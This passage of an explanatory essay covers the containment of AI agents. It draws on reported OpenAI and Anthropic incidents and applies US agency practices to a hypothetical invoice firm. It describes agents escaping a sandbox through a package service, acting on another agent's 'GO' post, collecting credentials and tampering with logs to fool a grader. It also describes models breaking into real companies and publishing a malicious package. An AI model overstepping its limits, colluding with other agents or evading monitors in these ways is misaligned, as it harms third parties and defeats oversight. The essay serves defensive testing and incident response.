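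Some agents declined to join the attack. Another recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated the message as authorisation, although any agent could have written it.

### Anthropic's machines that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found six evaluation runs from three incidents. In each incident, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise where the player breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

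Because of the mix-up with its evaluation partner, Irregular, the machines were online. The models were told in the prompt that the machines were offline, but no control enforced this, so they did not have to bypass anything to reach the internet.

The three models reacted differently once the sentence turned out to be false, though Anthropic points out that three incidents are not an experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it decided that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

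Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the evaluations began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That may well be right, but the machines would still have been connected to the internet.

### Whether any containment can hold

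Agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated by combining previously unknown flaws. Some critics conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever people build to confine it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that an ordinary virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) exposes too much code to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

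Matthew Green, a cryptographer whose essay Willison quotes, worries about channels that agents are already allowed to use. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes and still changed one another's behaviour through a shared store of packages. Personal agents share email, chat and documents, so an instruction that hijacks one agent could spread to others like a computer worm. Isolating each agent more strictly would not stop this, because the agents are useful only if something connects them.

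*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the OpenAI incident shows incomplete enforcement. Restricting direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, because a package service could still make requests for the agents. Every run could write to the same storage, which violated secure information flow, and the access meant for fetching packages gave the agents far more access than they needed. The paper concludes that these failures do not mean containment is inherently ineffective, but it concedes that complete containment is difficult to build, especially where it depends on large, general-purpose services.

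One weakness of the reply is that anyone can describe any escape afterwards as incomplete mediation, so no incident could count against the principles. The critics have a similar problem, since they can say of any sandbox that holds that a stronger agent would have escaped. For the disagreement to be real, each side has to predict something in advance.

A trial could test whether the design principles predict which sandboxes will fail. A laboratory would build two sandboxes, one with a general-purpose package service and one with only a small, read-only store of approved packages. It would give the same agents equal time to escape from each, then repeat the trial with more capable models. If escapes from the narrow sandbox stayed near zero while escapes from the other rose, that would suggest the principles are predictive. It would be evidence against them if the narrow sandbox also began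 to fail, through flaws that reviewers had missed when checking it against the principles. The laboratory should run the trial on a network with no connection to real systems.

The evidence is mixed for now. Anthropic's incidents don't show whether capable agents can break strong containment, because the machines were open and the models used basic techniques. OpenAI's incident supports both sides. The message board began with a login that OpenAI had handed out, and exploiting it took no great capability. The later stages relied on previously unknown flaws, and the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt service going online.

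The critics seem right about large general-purpose software, and the reply seems right that much of what failed had an identifiable cause. The deeper disagreement may be about what legitimate work should give up for a narrower boundary. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment, which closed the route but also took away a service that legitimate tasks relied on.

A firm can act before the dispute is settled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. The invoice firm can limit the damage even if it doubts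 its sandbox. An agent that escaped onto the firm's network would still be restricted by the payment service's list, as long as the agent could not reach the credentials of the clerks who edit that list.

### The ten practices in the US document

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten October 2026 practices expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting, and the National Law Review summarises all of them. A small firm can adapt most of the practices.

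| Stage | Practices | A version for the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | A short list of permitted network addresses, and a drill for switching the agent off |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and protecting the monitors | A log that the agent cannot edit |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Records of refused tool calls as well as completed ones |
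| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | A full set of tests before payments resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | A call to any supplier whose prices leaked |

The document also calls for senior leadership to accept the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. At the invoice firm, the head of finance would probably do this, and should see the residual risks in the register as well as the names of the controls.

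### Attempting what the control forbids

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want operators to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The simplest test is to attempt the forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it. The invoice firm could start with this test.

| What to attempt | Expected result | Assumption it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay one euro to an unlisted account, through every payment tool and by a direct request with the agent's credential | Refusal each time | Every route passes the check |
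| Edit the approved list, the gateway's rules and the log with the agent's credential | Refusal each time | The agent cannot alter the check |
| Open the payroll with the ledger credential | Refusal | Permissions fit the task |
| Reach an outside address from the agent's machine, directly and through each service it can use | No connection | The isolation exists |
| Put a wrong account number into a batch that awaits approval | The approver rejects it | The approver understands the request |

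A person or a script, not the agent, should send these requests. The unlisted account should belong to the firm, so that the firm keeps the euro if the control fails. The test of the approver needs the same precaution.

Each refusal test also needs a matching test that should succeed. If the agent's bank credential has expired, the payment service will reject a payment to an unlisted account, but it will reject every other payment too. The tester should pay one euro to a listed account with the same credential, and check that the reason given for refusing the unlisted payment is the missing approval.

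Testing an enforced rule takes much less work than testing a written one. The firm would have needed about 58,000 test invoices to show that the agent rarely breaks rule 1. The payment service compares an account with a list and should give the same answer to the same request every time, so sending the one-euro payment a thousand times adds very little information. The tester needs varied requests instead. Suppose the firm finds four ways to submit a payment and tries five cases on each: an unlisted account, another supplier's account, 5,001 euros, a negative amount and a foreign currency. A script could run these 20 tests every night. The tester should also remove an account from the list and immediately try to pay it, which would expose a service that reuses old approvals.

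The two laboratories' incidents show why the connection test has to include indirect routes. Trying to open any outside page from the evaluation machines would have revealed Anthropic's mistake at once. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same test. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service.

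AI systems can search for routes that a tester would not think of. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. The October practices allow AI testers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because both incidents began as tests.

The choice of task matters in such an exercise. The evaluation behind the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board. A test in which every task has a solution may therefore miss the behaviour that puts the most strain on the controls. The invoice firm could include an overdue invoice from a supplier with no approved account and watch what the agent tries.

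### Decoys beyond the boundary

A decoy, often called a canary, is something no legitimate task would use, such as a file of false payroll data or a credential that grants no access but raises an alarm when used. The October practices recommend canaries for detecting agents that exceed their intended bounds, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. The firm should place its decoys outside the area the agent is allowed to use, because a decoy inside the mailbox would raise an alarm whenever the agent did its job.

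An alarm from a decoy is strong evidence that some boundary has failed, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the boundaries held, because an agent may have crossed one away from the decoy. Decoy credentials look particularly useful after the OpenAI incident, in which agents collected credentials wherever they found them and passed them on.

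The alarm also needs testing. The firm can open the decoy file itself, time how long a person takes to respond, and check that the agent cannot delete the alert. The agencies recommend deliberately attacking the monitors and assuming that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitors. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs to fool an automated grader, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

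OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on those evaluations. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, and the next one may look different.

### Testing again after every change

A control that worked last month may not work today. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who did not realise that a change affected security. At the invoice firm, a developer might add a tool for standing orders while the bank updates its interface, and neither would have a reason to think of the approved list. The firm should run its tests after any change to the tools, the credentials, the network or the payment service, and also on a fixed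 schedule, since the bank may not announce its changes.

After an incident, the October practices suggest replaying the agent's actions to confirm that the new controls would have caught them. This is necessary, but it tests only the route already found. In OpenAI's timeline, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed, but agents got through about a day and a half after the first attempt. A tester who stopped after those three failures would have wrongly concluded that the repair worked.

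### What an outside auditor adds

The October practices recommend independent auditors for the controls, monitoring and incident detection procedures. People who built a boundary tend to test only the routes they had already thought of. Anthropic and Irregular were separate organisations, but both were running the evaluation, and each could assume that the other had taken care of the network. An auditor should not help operate the system, and should attempt the forbidden actions instead of reading the documents that describe them.

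After the incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They can check whether OpenAI's account is accurate, but they came too late to prevent the incident. A firm as small as the one in the example may not be able to afford an auditor for every change, but a colleague from another department, given the register and the agent's credential, would probably find many problems in an afternoon.

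### Stopping an agent

Each way of stopping the invoice agent leaves something running.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model's output | New tool calls | Scripts already running, and payments waiting in a queue |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Further requests that use them, including a thief's | Access through credentials that nobody knew the agent had |
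| Cut off the agent's network access | Traffic from its machine | Use of copied credentials elsewhere |
| Freeze payments at the payment service | Every payment not yet sent, including genuine ones | Payments that have already left |

Halting the output is quick, and is enough if the agent has only just begun to go wrong. If the agent has had time to start other programs or copy a credential, the firm needs the other measures as well. Revoking a credential fails if the agent can make a new one. In OpenAI's case, agents in a later run found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access, so responders had to rebuild systems as well as revoke credentials.

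Finding everything that needs to be stopped can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI began halting the evaluation runs within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all workloads using the internal model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises organisations to prepare by listing every role, key and token an agent can use, deciding what they can isolate without breaking their operations, and estimating the consequences of doing nothing.

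Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns of the opposite danger, that an organisation unable to tell how far an incident has spread may suspend much more than it needs to. If the invoice firm's log links each payment to a request and an employee, finance can hold only the suspicious payments. Without those links, it may have to freeze all 1,000 of the month's invoices.

Someone also has to decide to stop the agents. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, and advised that the evaluation could continue. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is still a stated control, but OpenAI is building software that would enforce the stop by terminating an evaluation when nobody responds. The October practices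 also call for shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so that agents do not keep working unobserved.

### What a stop cannot undo

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then other systems had run it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to reach more of a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found suspicious transcripts. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, so the stop came up to three months after they were affected.

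Revoking a credential does not recover data that someone has already copied, and deleting the invoice agent's memory does not recall an email it has already sent. The people affected can still limit the harm if they know about it, for instance by changing their passwords. The agencies therefore want operators to also notify third parties that were not the final target.

Responders can also destroy evidence. If the firm wipes the agent's machine before copying the log, it may never learn which suppliers received the wrong email. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage. The October practices recommend keeping refused tool calls too, because they can show what an agent was trying to do before it found something that worked.

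Before a restart, the agencies want operators to rebuild from copies they have verified, repair the flaws the agent used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work. They also want a record of the risk the organisation accepts by resuming. OpenAI restarts its research workloads one by one. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

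A delay before an action takes effect gives a stop more time to work. The invoice firm could have the payment service hold the first payment to any newly listed account for two working days. A supplier would hardly notice the delay on an invoice due in 30 days, and a clerk who learned of a forged letter the next morning could still cancel the payment.
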